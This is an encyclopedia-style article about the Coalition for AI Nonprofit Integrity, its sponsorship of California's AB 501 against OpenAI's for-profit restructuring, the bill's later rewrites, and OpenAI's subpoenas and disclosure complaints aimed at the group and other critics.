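# The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity and the opposition to OpenAI's restructuring

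## The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity and the plan it opposed

The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) is a small California nonprofit that campaigned to keep OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, under the control of a charity. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and from 2019 it ran its business through a for-profit arm that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it announced a plan that would have ended this control. Early in 2025 CANI appeared as the sponsor of Assembly Bill 501, a measure to block such a change, as Bloomberg Law's *California Bill Would Block OpenAI From For-Profit Conversion* (2025) reported.

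Neither the bill nor the December plan went through. In October 2025, OpenAI completed a revised restructuring that, by its own account, leaves the nonprofit in control of the business. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had first negotiated concessions, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). A later attempt to reverse the outcome by ballot initiative failed. CANI was one of several opponents. Some web pages confuse it with EyesOnOpenAI, a separate coalition of more than 50 California foundations, labour groups and nonprofits.

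### OpenAI's structure before the dispute

The original OpenAI is a Delaware "non-stock corporation", which has no shareholders to whom it could pay profits. Its registration papers include a certificate of incorporation filed on 8 December 2015 (OpenAI, 2017). OpenAI registered in California as a nonprofit that would do research to advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Complaints about OpenAI's fidelity to this purpose predate the plan that CANI opposed. In January 2024, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2024) quoted that wording to Bonta and urged him to investigate whether he should seek to dissolve the nonprofit.

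Donations paid for the early work. *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024), the post that set out the December plan, reports $137 million in cash donations. Less than a third of that came from Elon Musk, a co-founder who later left and started a rival company, xAI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also gave computing credits and discounts. By 2019 OpenAI estimated that it would need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which was more than donors were going to supply. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

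OpenAI responded by creating a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, as a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners share in the profits without running it. The nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were the limited partners.

Several rules put the mission ahead of the investors' interests. The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership, and only a minority of its members could hold a financial stake. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the partnership's duty to the OpenAI Charter, the company's statement of principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake", as OpenAI's announcement put it. Returns were also capped. Fortune (2019) reported that the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

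The arrangement attracted over $100 million in a first funding round, then $1 billion from Microsoft. In 2019, OpenAI wrote that it might update the structure "as the world changes".

### What a charitable purpose requires

In 2020, OpenAI amended its articles of incorporation to restate its purpose as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The articles also rule out private gain. OpenAI presents this as new wording for the same goal, but the purpose is also a legal commitment. A nonprofit's directors may sell its property, but they must get fair value and use the proceeds for the stated purpose. They cannot give the property to private owners or free existing assets from these limits by rewriting the purpose. Lawyers call property held on these terms charitable assets.

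California's Department of Justice took this view of OpenAI before the company published its full plan. In a December 2024 letter, Deputy Attorney General Christopher Lamerdin cited clauses in the articles that make OpenAI's assets "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose", according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*.

Shareholders can sue directors who misuse a company's money, and the named beneficiaries of a private trust can sue the trustee. A charity's beneficiary is the public at large, and if everyone could sue, charities would spend much of their money on lawyers. The law therefore leaves enforcement mainly to the attorney general, a state's chief legal officer. A few others, such as a charity's own directors, may also sue, but an ordinary citizen who thinks a charity has strayed can usually only complain to the attorney general. In the San Francisco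 Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a group of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders did this, relying on California case law to argue that Bonta had a duty to act.

Two attorneys general had authority over OpenAI. Delaware's, Kathleen Jennings, supervises charities that incorporate there, and Bonta supervises those that operate and hold assets in California. Both have wide discretion. By the spring of 2025, Bonta had opened an investigation and requested documents from OpenAI but had declined to join a lawsuit Musk had brought against the company, according to Politico's *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links to proposal* (2025). Opponents who doubted that the attorneys general would stop OpenAI could instead try to get the legislature to change the law, as CANI did.

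A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with ordinary shareholders, whose directors must balance a stated public purpose with the shareholders' interests. Under the 2019 agreements, by contrast, the mission outranked the investors' returns. A public benefit corporation's property is not charitable, so an attorney general does not supervise its use as they would a charity's. In Delaware, only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue over whether the directors have balanced these interests properly.

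### The plan of December 2024

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI published a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a Delaware public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and OpenAI's mission as its stated public purpose. The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the existing business for shares in the new company, at a value that independent financial advisers would set.

The post strongly implied that the nonprofit would lose control of OpenAI, though it did not say so explicitly. The new corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would no longer govern the development of AGI but would become a large shareholder, hire its own leadership and staff, and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

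The main reason was money. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had just raised $6.6 billion, the largest venture capital round in history at the time, and wanted more. Some potential investors may have stayed away because of the unusual structure and the cap on profits. OpenAI wrote that investors wanted to back it but, at this scale, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Nonprofit control was probably part of the problem too. Investors reportedly balked at it after the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days.

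OpenAI also argued that the change would be good for the nonprofit. It said the nonprofit's shares would be worth many times what donors had given and would make it one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history. OpenAI said the existing structure made it hard for the nonprofit to do much besides control the business, and did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people who would finance the mission. The second complaint is odd because OpenAI's 2019 announcement had offered the investors' subordinate position as a guarantee of good faith.

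There is a serious argument for OpenAI's plan. If the most advanced AI needs tens of billions of dollars, and investors will not provide the money on the old terms, a nonprofit that insists on control could be left with a laboratory that no longer matters. Other companies would then build AGI, perhaps with no charitable mission.

The opposing argument depends on how the charitable purpose is defined. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which former OpenAI staff, legal scholars and others sent to the two attorneys general in April 2025, distinguished building AGI from ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. Only the second is OpenAI's legal purpose. More capital clearly helps build AGI, but whether it helps humanity benefit depends on who decides how the company develops and uses the technology. The signatories considered the nonprofit's control so central to the mission that giving it up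 would violate the purpose. A fair price for the shares does not answer this objection. Financial advisers can estimate the value of a stake in the business, but it is much harder to say how much money for hospitals and schools would make up for losing the power to halt an unsafe product.

### The coalition's formation, officers and aims

According to reports of its state filings, CANI was incorporated on 15 January 2025 in San Rafael, a city north of San Francisco. This date is better supported than the 2024 date given on some web pages. Politico wrote at the start of May 2025 that the group had incorporated so recently that its funding had yet to appear in tax documents, which would also fit a start in late 2024. But the group's first known public act was sponsoring the bill in February 2025, about two months after OpenAI published its plan and a month after the reported incorporation.

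Few people are publicly connected with running the group. Its president was Jeffrey Mark Gardner, though OpenAI later questioned his actual role. Joel Aurora was secretary and finance officer. Politico found that state filings listed Aurora as CANI's agent, who accepts legal papers on its behalf, and described him as a lawyer at the "high-powered" firm Nielsen Merksamer Parrinello Gross & Leoni. Becky Warren spoke for the group to the press.

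Warren called CANI a "grassroots" organisation. The word usually suggests a group of ordinary members, but in the reported statements Warren doesn't say how many members CANI has or how anyone could join. Techreport (2025), a technology news site, went further and wrote that "nonprofits, researchers, and consumer advocates" had founded the group. The article named none of them and mostly retold Politico's reporting, so it is weak evidence of who founded CANI.

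CANI's aims are clearer than its membership. Warren told Politico that the group stood for one principle, that an organisation set up to build human-level AI for the good of humanity "should remain true to that mission". CANI's website called for OpenAI's assets, which it put at hundreds of billions of dollars, to go to nonprofit purposes. The figure presumably refers to the value of the whole business, since cash donations came to $137 million. The demand goes beyond keeping the nonprofit in control. Investors and employees had a contractual claim to part of the profits, up to their caps, and a demand that all the assets serve nonprofit purposes leaves open what would happen to that claim.

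### Donors and endorsers

The evidence for who gave CANI money is different from the evidence for who agreed with it, but accounts of its support tend to treat the two groups as one.

In an email to Politico, Warren denied that Musk funded the group and named two sources of money. One was Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who ran briefly for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2016 and has supported legal protection for AI whistleblowers. He also represented the twelve former OpenAI employees who, Fortune reported, asked a federal judge in April 2025 for permission to weigh in on Musk's lawsuit. The other source was the family of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI engineer and whistleblower who died in 2024. Officials ruled his death a suicide, which his family disputes. Politico gave no amounts, so the share of the campaign that these gifts paid for is unknown.

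Warren also pointed to support from three of the best-known researchers in AI: Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate; Yann LeCun, then at Meta; and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. There is no evidence that any of them gave money. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Bill that would have blocked OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit*, listed Russell, LeCun, Lessig and himself among the signatories of a petition for Assembly Bill 501. A person can sign a petition for a bill without joining or vouching for the group that sponsors it, and without knowing who pays for the campaign.

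Hinton's support for CANI is less certain because it rests on Warren's statement. Marcus did not mention Hinton, though he said many others had signed. According to Fortune, Hinton and Russell both signed the Not For Private Gain letter, so Hinton's opposition to OpenAI's plan is well documented. LeCun's employer competes with OpenAI and urged Bonta in December 2024 to block the conversion, which complicates his position.

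Warren said the funders "included" Lessig and the Balaji family, which implies there were others, but the others have never been named. Even once due, CANI's tax filings were unlikely to reveal them, because most American nonprofits may remove donors' names from the public copy of their annual return. When OpenAI wrote to Gardner in the spring of 2025 to ask who was funding CANI, the group therefore had no general duty to publish a full list, and it did not offer one.

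## Assembly Bill 501, the bill to block the conversion

Diane Papan, a Democratic Assembly member from San Mateo, introduced Assembly Bill 501 (AB 501), and CANI sponsored it, according to Politico. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that proposes the idea, often helps with the wording and lobbies for it. The bill's subject changed three times between February 2025 and September 2026, when it became law under the same number. The only version that concerned OpenAI lasted ten days.

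### The February and March texts

Papan introduced AB 501 on 10 February 2025. The first text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 501* (2026), dealt with forming nonprofit mutual benefit corporations, which serve their own members. It would have required two people instead of one to sign the founding papers if those papers named no directors. This was almost certainly a placeholder. California legislators must introduce new bills by a February deadline, and they often file something trivial and add the real content later. Only the text that replaced this one could have halted OpenAI's conversion, although Politico wrote that the bill "in its initial form" could have done so.

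The replacement text came on 24 March through "author's amendments", which a committee chair can put into a bill at the author's request without a hearing or a vote. It would have added a short chapter to the state's Corporations Code, creating a new legal category, the "startup venture capital nonprofit", and restricting what a charity in that category could do with its property. The text did not mention OpenAI, as Bloomberg Law noted the next day.

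### Which charities the bill covered

A charity would fall into the category if it met at least three of six conditions within any ten-year period. Bloomberg Law's opening summary gave only the revenue condition, which made the bill look much broader than it was.

| Condition in the March text | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|
| Revenue of at least $100 million over any five years, according to the charity's tax returns | Probably met. Cash donations came to $137 million in total, but the result depends on how they fell across the years |
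| Ownership or control of for-profit companies with more than $1 billion in outside investment | Met. The 2024 funding round alone raised $6.6 billion |
| A financial interest in those companies, or the promise of one, for current or former officers, directors or employees | Met. Employees were limited partners in the for-profit arm |
| Departure of a majority of the board within 12 months | Met. Only one of the six directors in office at the start of November 2023 was still on the board at the end of that month |
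| Pay of more than $5 million in a year for officers, directors, trustees and key employees | Uncertain, and not needed |
| Pay amounting to more than 75 percent of the charity's expenses in a year | Uncertain, and not needed |

The outside investment, the employees' stakes and the turnover on the board would have been enough for OpenAI to meet the bill's definition. Board departures are an odd criterion for defining a type of charity, and the drafters probably included them to describe OpenAI.

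OpenAI's incorporation in Delaware would not have exempted it from the bill. The bill used the definition of "charitable corporation" in California's existing law on the supervision of charities, which includes corporations from other states that do business or hold property in California for charitable purposes.

### What the bill prohibited

The main prohibition was on transfers. A charity in the category could not transfer assets with a market value of more than $100 million to an "acquiring entity" in a single transaction. Each of these terms had a wide definition:

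- An acquiring entity was any individual or for-profit organisation, including the charity's own subsidiaries.
- Assets included inventions, trade secrets, know-how and even relationships, as well as the right to use or control property.
- A transfer could be a sale, a licence, a lease, an exchange or any other surrender of ownership, use or control, in whole or in part.
- A single transaction took in everything that passed to the same acquirer within 60 months, including through intermediaries. A charity could not get around the limit by splitting a billion-dollar deal into pieces of $90 million.

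The bill also prohibited a charity in the category from changing its own legal form to one that was wholly or partly for-profit. The forbidden forms included the "public benefit corporation", which the bill did not define. In California law this is the usual name for an ordinary charity, while in Delaware it means the kind of for-profit company that OpenAI planned to create. The drafters presumably meant the Delaware kind, but a court would have had to settle the term's meaning.

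The bill made no exception for a charity that received a fair price or for a deal that the attorney general had approved. It would have required the attorney general to "take all necessary actions" to enforce the law, which would have removed much of the discretion that worried OpenAI's opponents. However, it gave nobody else a new right to sue.

### How it would have applied to OpenAI's plan

The ban on changing legal form would probably not have stopped the December 2024 plan, although it looks like the clause aimed at OpenAI. The ban applied to the charity itself, and under the plan the nonprofit would have remained a nonprofit. Only its for-profit arm would have become a public benefit corporation.

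The bill's ban on transfers would have stopped the conversion, because the nonprofit's planned exchange of its interest in the business for shares counted as a transfer and the new for-profit company counted as an acquiring entity.

In February 2025, a group of investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. According to Fortune (2025), Altman had reportedly suggested that the company pay the nonprofit around half as much. Half of Musk's offer is nearly 500 times the bill's $100 million limit, so the exchange would have been illegal even at a very low valuation. Paying the nonprofit more would not have made it legal, because the bill prohibited transfers above that limit at any price. The nonprofit's loss of control over the business would also have counted as a transfer if that control was worth more than $100 million.

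The bill might have come too late to block the conversion. A California law normally takes effect on the 1 January after the governor signs it, unless it has an urgency clause, which requires a two-thirds vote in both houses. The March text had no urgency clause, so even if the bill had passed in 2025, it would have taken effect in January 2026, after OpenAI completed its revised restructuring in October 2025. Papan could have added an urgency clause later. A bill close to passage might also have made investors hesitate or made OpenAI hurry.

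### Other nonprofits and possible objections

Most charities would never have come close to meeting three of the six conditions. But a charity could have met three without having a for-profit subsidiary, so the bill could have covered organisations unconnected to startups or venture capital. For example, a nonprofit hospital group with large revenues and more than $5 million a year in executive pay would have been covered if most of its board had left within 12 months, even once. It then could not have sold a $150 million hospital to a for-profit chain, even if the attorney general thought the sale was good for patients.

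The bill would also have barred a research charity in the category from licensing a drug patent worth more than $100 million to a manufacturer, or to a company the charity owned, since subsidiaries counted as acquiring entities. This is a serious drawback, because charities often need a commercial partner to turn an invention into a product.

There is little public record of anyone raising such objections at the time. No committee heard the March text, and supporters and opponents of a California bill usually put their positions on record at committee hearings.

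Some of OpenAI's critics wanted less than the bill offered. Fred Blackwell, chief executive of the San Francisco Foundation, told KQED in April 2025 that the nonprofits petitioning Bonta were "not opposed to any conversion of nonprofit to for-profit". They wanted a proper accounting of the assets and an independent nonprofit afterward. Blackwell was talking about the petition rather than AB 501, but the bill would have prohibited even a conversion that met both demands.

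The argument for a flat ban is that it is easier to enforce. An attorney general judging whether a price is fair must bargain with a company that knows far more about its own technology. Under AB 501, the state would only have needed to show that the assets were worth more than $100 million. A ban also fits the Not For Private Gain letter's view that no price makes up for the nonprofit's loss of control.

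### The campaign for the bill

Supporters had little time to organise. On 25 March, a post on the online forum LessWrong, *New Bill AB 501 to Prevent OpenAI's Non-profit Conversion* (2025), described the bill as a way to hold nonprofits to the commitments in their charters. That was the aim, but the bill's criteria covered a charity's finances, its board turnover and the size of the deal, and did not include whether the deal served the charity's purpose.

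Supporters also gathered signatures online for an open letter, which Marcus, Russell, LeCun and Lessig signed. Marcus did not mention CANI, and it is unclear whether the group organised the letter. According to Marcus, the bill changed within days of his signing.

### The amendment of 3 April

On 3 April, Papan used the same procedure as in March to replace everything about nonprofits in AB 501 with provisions on aircraft liens. A lien is a claim on property as security for a debt, and it sometimes allows a mechanic who has not been paid for repairs to sell the plane. California law required the seller to advertise the sale in a local newspaper or, if the county had none, to post notices in three public places. The amended bill would have raised the number of places to five.

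Politico dated this change to March, but the official history, reproduced in LegiScan's *CA AB501* (2026), gives 3 April. Bloomberg Law's *California Bill to Block OpenAI’s For-Profit Move Gutted* (2025) reported that it happened "without announcement". California politicians call it "gut and amend" when a legislator replaces the whole content of a bill but keeps its number. The practice is common, and Papan had done much the same ten days earlier to insert the OpenAI language.

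David Burruto, Papan's district director, wrote to KQED that the office needed more time and resources to vet the bill and gather input because of "the complexity of the policy". This is plausible, since careful vetting would find problems such as the undefined term "public benefit corporation" and the possible effects on hospitals and research charities.

The reason given to KQED doesn't fully explain why Papan removed the nonprofit language. California's legislative session lasts two years, so an author who needs time can often leave a bill in committee and return to it the following January. AB 501 itself carried over into 2026 this way, as a bill about liens. Papan may have wanted to use the bill number for something that could advance sooner.

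Marcus offered a more suspicious account, writing in a post about the change that "Rumor has it that Altman called Papan just before the change". He gave no source or date for the call and did not say what Altman supposedly said. He did report that Papan's office had confirmed the amendment was real and not a clerical error, but that does not confirm the call. He later told KQED that "You have to smell lobbyists behind the scene", a suspicion that adds no evidence. Marcus had also signed the open letter, so he was not a neutral observer.

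OpenAI had a motive to lobby against the bill. KQED reported that SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had promised tens of billions of dollars if OpenAI became a for-profit corporation. OpenAI had also recently hired lobbyists in Sacramento for the first time, to oppose bills regulating AI. A call from Altman would therefore be legal and unsurprising, but it would not establish why Papan changed the bill.

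Neither side addressed the rumour in the statements that KQED and Politico published. Burruto explained the amendment without mentioning Altman, and OpenAI's comment to KQED was a reply to the nonprofits' petition. The call and any effect it might have had remain unconfirmed.

### The law that passed

Later amendments did not restore the nonprofit language. In May 2025, Papan amended the aircraft text to also require a notice at the airport if the seller knew where the plane was. On 5 January 2026, Papan replaced it with a bill against false liens. People had been using these false claims of debt to harass businesses and public officials, because they are easy to file and can damage the victim's credit.

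CANI no longer had a visible role in the bill. The Senate Committee on Public Safety's *Lawsuits, liens, and other encumbrances* (2026), an analysis for a June 2026 hearing, names the bill's author as its source and lists no known opposition. The Assembly passed the bill 75–0 in January, and the Senate passed it 39–0 in August.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 501 on 27 September 2026. According to the text on CalMatters, the law contains nothing about nonprofits. The maximum civil penalty for knowingly filing a false lien to harass someone rises from $5,000 to $15,000. The California Secretary of State must now notify a debtor within 21 days when a creditor files a financing statement, which is a public notice of a claim on the debtor's property. A person named in a false statement can challenge it with an affidavit, and the filing office must cancel the statement after 30 days unless a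 court intervenes.

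## OpenAI's complaints and subpoenas over the group's funding

OpenAI continued to look into who had paid for AB 501 after the part of the bill that concerned the company was removed. Between the spring of 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI wrote to CANI about its donors, tried to subpoena it and twice accused it of breaking California's disclosure laws. OpenAI also sent subpoenas to at least six other nonprofits that had criticised the company.

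### The letter to CANI

OpenAI first approached the group in a letter from its lawyer Ann O'Leary, a former chief of staff to Governor Newsom. Politico obtained the letter and reported on it on 1 May 2025. O'Leary asked to meet with CANI and its president, Jeffrey Mark Gardner. She also asked the group to disclose its funding sources and say whether it was affiliated or coordinating with Musk or anyone else. She accused Musk of a coordinated campaign to disrupt OpenAI for his own benefit, and wrote that several of CANI's public positions "echo themes and language" from that campaign.

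The letter to CANI had no legal force. Becky Warren, the group's spokesperson, told Politico that "this is not a Musk group" and that OpenAI was trying to distract people. She named Lawrence Lessig and Suchir Balaji's family as funders but did not give a full list. Musk did not respond to Politico, which found no definite sign of a link between him and CANI beyond OpenAI's suggestions.

Two weeks later, in a letter of 15 May to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) claimed more firmly that its most powerful detractors, many of whom would profit if it faltered, had "sponsored a false narrative" about it to advance their commercial interests. "Sponsored" suggests that somebody paid, but the only conduct OpenAI described in that passage was Musk's use of X, the social network he owns, which he did under his own name.

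### How Musk's lawsuit let OpenAI demand documents

A company normally needs a lawsuit to force a nonprofit to hand over records about its donors. In American federal courts, the two sides of a case can demand documents from each other through a process called discovery. They can also serve a third-party subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, on a person or organization outside the case. A lawyer for either side can issue one without asking the judge first.

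A subpoena can only cover documents that are relevant to a claim or defence in the case, and the work of producing them must be in proportion to what the case needs. Relevance is fairly easy to show, because a document doesn't have to prove anything by itself. A recipient who thinks a subpoena goes too far can object in writing, and the side that wants the documents must then ask a judge to enforce it. The recipient can also ask the judge to cancel, or quash, the subpoena. In practice both options require a lawyer, so a subpoena can be expensive even for someone who hands over nothing.

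Musk's lawsuit gave OpenAI this power. The suit was mainly about what OpenAI's founders had promised, which had little to do with CANI's donors. OpenAI had a better argument for asking about them after April 2025, when it filed counterclaims against Musk. OpenAI (2025) accused him of continued attacks on the company, including a "fake takeover bid", meaning the $97.4 billion offer of February 2025. Musk asked the court to dismiss the counterclaims. On 12 August, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused, ruling that he must face the allegation of a "years-long harassment campaign", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Loses Court Bid to Dismiss OpenAI’s Harassment Claim* (2025).

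If Musk had secretly paid nonprofits to attack OpenAI, the payments could have been evidence of such a campaign. OpenAI also had some reason to ask about Meta. Musk had asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to help finance the bid, according to a court filing that Fortune (2025) reported. Meta did not join the bid and argued that OpenAI should seek any documents from those who did.

### The complaints to the FPPC

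By July 2025, before the August ruling, OpenAI had tried to subpoena CANI about its funding and any connection to Musk, according to Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025), a summary of Politico's reporting. OpenAI then complained to the Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), which enforces California's lobbying and campaign finance disclosure laws. Anyone can file a complaint with the FPPC, with or without a lawsuit.

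In the July complaint, OpenAI alleged that CANI had not reported payments for lobbying, that its president was a sham and that it had hidden ties to Musk. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI believed the group had committed "multiple violations of the Political Reform Act", the state law that governs lobbying reports. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI called Gardner a "prop" whose role was to "hide the true identity" of one of its opponents. The groups OpenAI targeted denied any ties to Musk or Meta, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

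The lobbying allegation did not depend on the one about Musk, because a group that spends enough on influencing a California bill has to report the spending, whoever its donors are. CANI had sponsored a bill and had a spokesperson and a lawyer at a well-known political law firm, so it was reasonable to ask whether it should have filed reports. But lobbying reports mostly cover a group's spending and generally omit its donors, so OpenAI could have won the complaint without learning their names.

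The FPPC dismissed the complaint that autumn for lack of evidence. The dismissal was a setback for OpenAI's account of CANI, but it doesn't establish that Lessig and the Balaji family were the only significant donors.

OpenAI filed another complaint in February 2026, mainly against Alexander Oldham, who proposed ballot measures on AI in California and later withdrew them. It also accused CANI, which had pursued its own ballot initiative, of failing to report likely contributions. Campaign finance law was a more promising way to find out who was paying, because California requires committees that raise money for ballot measures to name anyone who gives $100 or more. But OpenAI had only inferred that contributions were likely, and would have needed evidence that somebody had made them. It is unclear how the FPPC resolved this complaint, and the accusations against Oldham and CANI remain unproven.

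### The subpoenas to other critics

CANI was one of many targets. By October 2025 at least seven nonprofits had disclosed that they had received subpoenas from OpenAI, according to Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, an article for The Verge:

- CANI.
- Encode, an AI policy group with three employees.
- The Midas Project, a watchdog whose founder, Tyler Johnston, is its only employee.
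- The San Francisco Foundation, which had petitioned Bonta over OpenAI's charitable assets.
- The Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from AI.
- Ekō, which campaigns against corporate abuses.
- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a legal nonprofit.

OpenAI also served some people individually, including Johnston, Encode's general counsel Nathan Calvin, and Future of Life Institute president Max Tegmark.

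The fullest public record of the demands is the list of nine requests to Encode. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, published it himself so that people could judge what the subpoena was about. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, reproduced the text along with some very hostile criticism of OpenAI. Five of the requests concerned money from Musk, or contact with Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute. The other four had no such limit:

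- Records showing every source of Encode's funding, with the amount and date of each contribution.
- All documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure, and any possible change to it.
- All documents and communications about SB 53, a California bill on transparency at large AI companies, or its potential effect on OpenAI.
- All documents and communications about Musk's bid, or any other bid for OpenAI or its assets.

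The funding request was in one way the most modest of these, because OpenAI asked for documents "sufficient to show" the donors, and a simple list might have satisfied that. But it covered every donor, including people with no connection to Musk or any AI company. American courts give some protection to donors' names, because people may stop supporting an unpopular cause if its opponents can find out who they are. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state attorney general the names of their major donors. A private company would probably have struggled to justify a demand for every donor's name.

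Other recipients described similar demands. OpenAI reportedly asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology for everything it had on AB 501, months after the bill had stopped dealing with nonprofits, and on SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Newsom had vetoed in 2024. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told Field that its subpoena contained a few specific questions about Musk, Zuckerberg and Meta, followed by a request for everything connected to OpenAI's structure and governance. Bell called it a "fishing expedition". The foundation had met OpenAI's representatives months earlier and told them it had no relationship with Musk.

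Johnston said he would not have objected to a question about Musk. The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the year before, and he joked that "If Musk were funding us, he'd have to be very thrifty about it." He said OpenAI in effect wanted a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public the group had spoken to about the restructuring. The Midas Project had helped publish *The OpenAI Files*, a long report that drew on confidential conversations with former OpenAI staff. Full compliance would have disclosed those conversations to OpenAI.

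Johnston found a lawyer and avoided handing over everything. He then tried to buy legal insurance for the group, but every insurer turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Encode's lawyers worked for free, which Calvin estimated saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

### The judge's doubts

In late August 2025, Musk's lawyers also tried in court to stop OpenAI from getting documents from Meta about the bid, calling OpenAI's discovery "expansive" and irrelevant to that phase of the case. OpenAI replied that its requests were targeted and would "span weeks, not years", according to The Star's *Musk's lawyers try to stop OpenAI obtaining bid documents from Meta* (2025).

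Field reported that a judge who had earlier allowed OpenAI to look into Musk's attempts to acquire the company was reconsidering after seeing how much discovery OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening". Koenig (2025) reported on 29 August, in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, that a magistrate judge, who handles such disputes for the trial judge, had blocked, for the time being, further discovery on the offer and on any involvement by Meta and Zuckerberg.

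The reported ruling was about the takeover bid and Meta, though critics of OpenAI sometimes cite it as if the judge had condemned the subpoenas to nonprofits. It did undercut some of OpenAI's requests to Encode, since one of the nine was about the bid and two others mentioned Meta. OpenAI served a subpoena on the Future of Life Institute on 2 October, more than a month after the ruling.

The subpoenas seem to have produced little. Calvin said that Encode formally objected to the request for private communications and that OpenAI never replied. Kwon wrote in October that Encode's lawyer had said some documents did not exist and had refused to respond to other requests. Discovery had closed by then, and OpenAI still had no answer to most of its questions.

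### The evidence of secret rival funding

O'Leary's letter relied on the similarity between CANI's arguments and Musk's. This is weak evidence, because Public Citizen had made much the same complaint before Musk first sued.

AB 501 would also have been an odd bill for Musk to fund if he really wanted to buy OpenAI, because the March text's limit on transfers would have blocked his own offer. This point is weaker if the bid was fake, as OpenAI claimed, since a rival who only wanted to slow OpenAI down might have welcomed a law that blocked every buyer.

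CANI's undisclosed donors are a better reason for suspicion. The group had professional help that most new grassroots organisations can't afford, which suggests that somebody with money may have been involved, although it is unclear how much CANI paid. This doesn't indicate that the person was Musk, and many donors prefer to stay anonymous for ordinary reasons, such as avoiding a dispute with a very large company.

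Gardner, according to Gizmodo, lived in New York and prepared people for the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. He was a surprising choice to lead a California coalition on AI policy. Someone who wanted a figurehead might have picked him, but so might a small group that needed a willing volunteer. Even if OpenAI was right that Gardner had little real authority, that would not show who controlled the group.

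The most ridiculed detail was that Gardner's home belonged to a company called Tesla Place, LLC. OpenAI suspected a connection to Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla. The San Francisco Standard asked about the name and got an innocent explanation, which other outlets retold differently. According to The Decoder, the elderly couple who own the house chose the name because their street used to be called Tesla Street. "Elon doesn't know anything about it," they said. Gizmodo attributed the explanation to Gardner and said the name came from a street where he used to live. The Decoder's version is probably closer to the original, since it quotes the couple directly. Both versions trace the name to a street, and nobody has produced evidence against that.

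OpenAI had more reason to suspect one of the other groups, the Future of Life Institute, because Musk gave it $10 million for AI safety research in 2015. But he announced the gift that January, before OpenAI existed, so it almost certainly was not meant to fund a campaign against its restructuring. Encode denied that Musk funded it, and Calvin said the group had never spoken to Musk.

Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial in the spring of 2026, but the trial was unlikely to reveal CANI's donors. The jury had to decide whether Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had lied about keeping a nonprofit structure when Musk donated $38 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk’s Ketamine Use Can’t Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial*. OpenAI denied Musk's allegations. The jury's question had almost nothing to do with who had paid for a state bill in 2025, and the court had already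 postponed discovery on the bid. It is unclear whether any witness discussed payments to critics. OpenAI's opponents did take evidence about the company itself from the trial. In Economic Security Project's May 2026 press release, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), the separate coalition of that name cited "potential governance failures" at OpenAI and asked Bonta to reopen his agreement with the company.

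### Kwon's defence and the charge of intimidation

The evidence against CANI was thin, but OpenAI could not have known what it would find before it looked. Kwon argued that OpenAI had a right to look. Musk was suing OpenAI while running a competing company, and several organisations were campaigning for the outcome he wanted. If a competitor was secretly paying them, legislators and attorneys general who believed they spoke independently for the public were being misled. OpenAI did not meet this standard of openness itself. Futurism's *Open Secrets* reported that OpenAI funded a child safety coalition in 2026 without telling the groups it approached.

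Kwon's case was strongest against Encode, which had chosen to enter the litigation. It filed an amicus brief (an outsider's statement of its views to a court) supporting Musk's effort to stop the restructuring. Kwon thought it strange for a safety group to side with Musk and noted that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. thezvi replied that Encode's support for Musk was not strange, because a safety group that thought the restructuring would make AI more dangerous had good reason to support a lawsuit against it.

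The defence is harder to apply to the others. Kwon said in a second post that OpenAI had subpoenaed groups that campaigned in support of Musk's opposition to the restructuring because their campaigns raised questions about who funded them and whether they were coordinating. That reasoning would justify subpoenaing almost any organised critic of the restructuring. Johnston pointed out that neither he nor The Midas Project had been involved in Musk's case.

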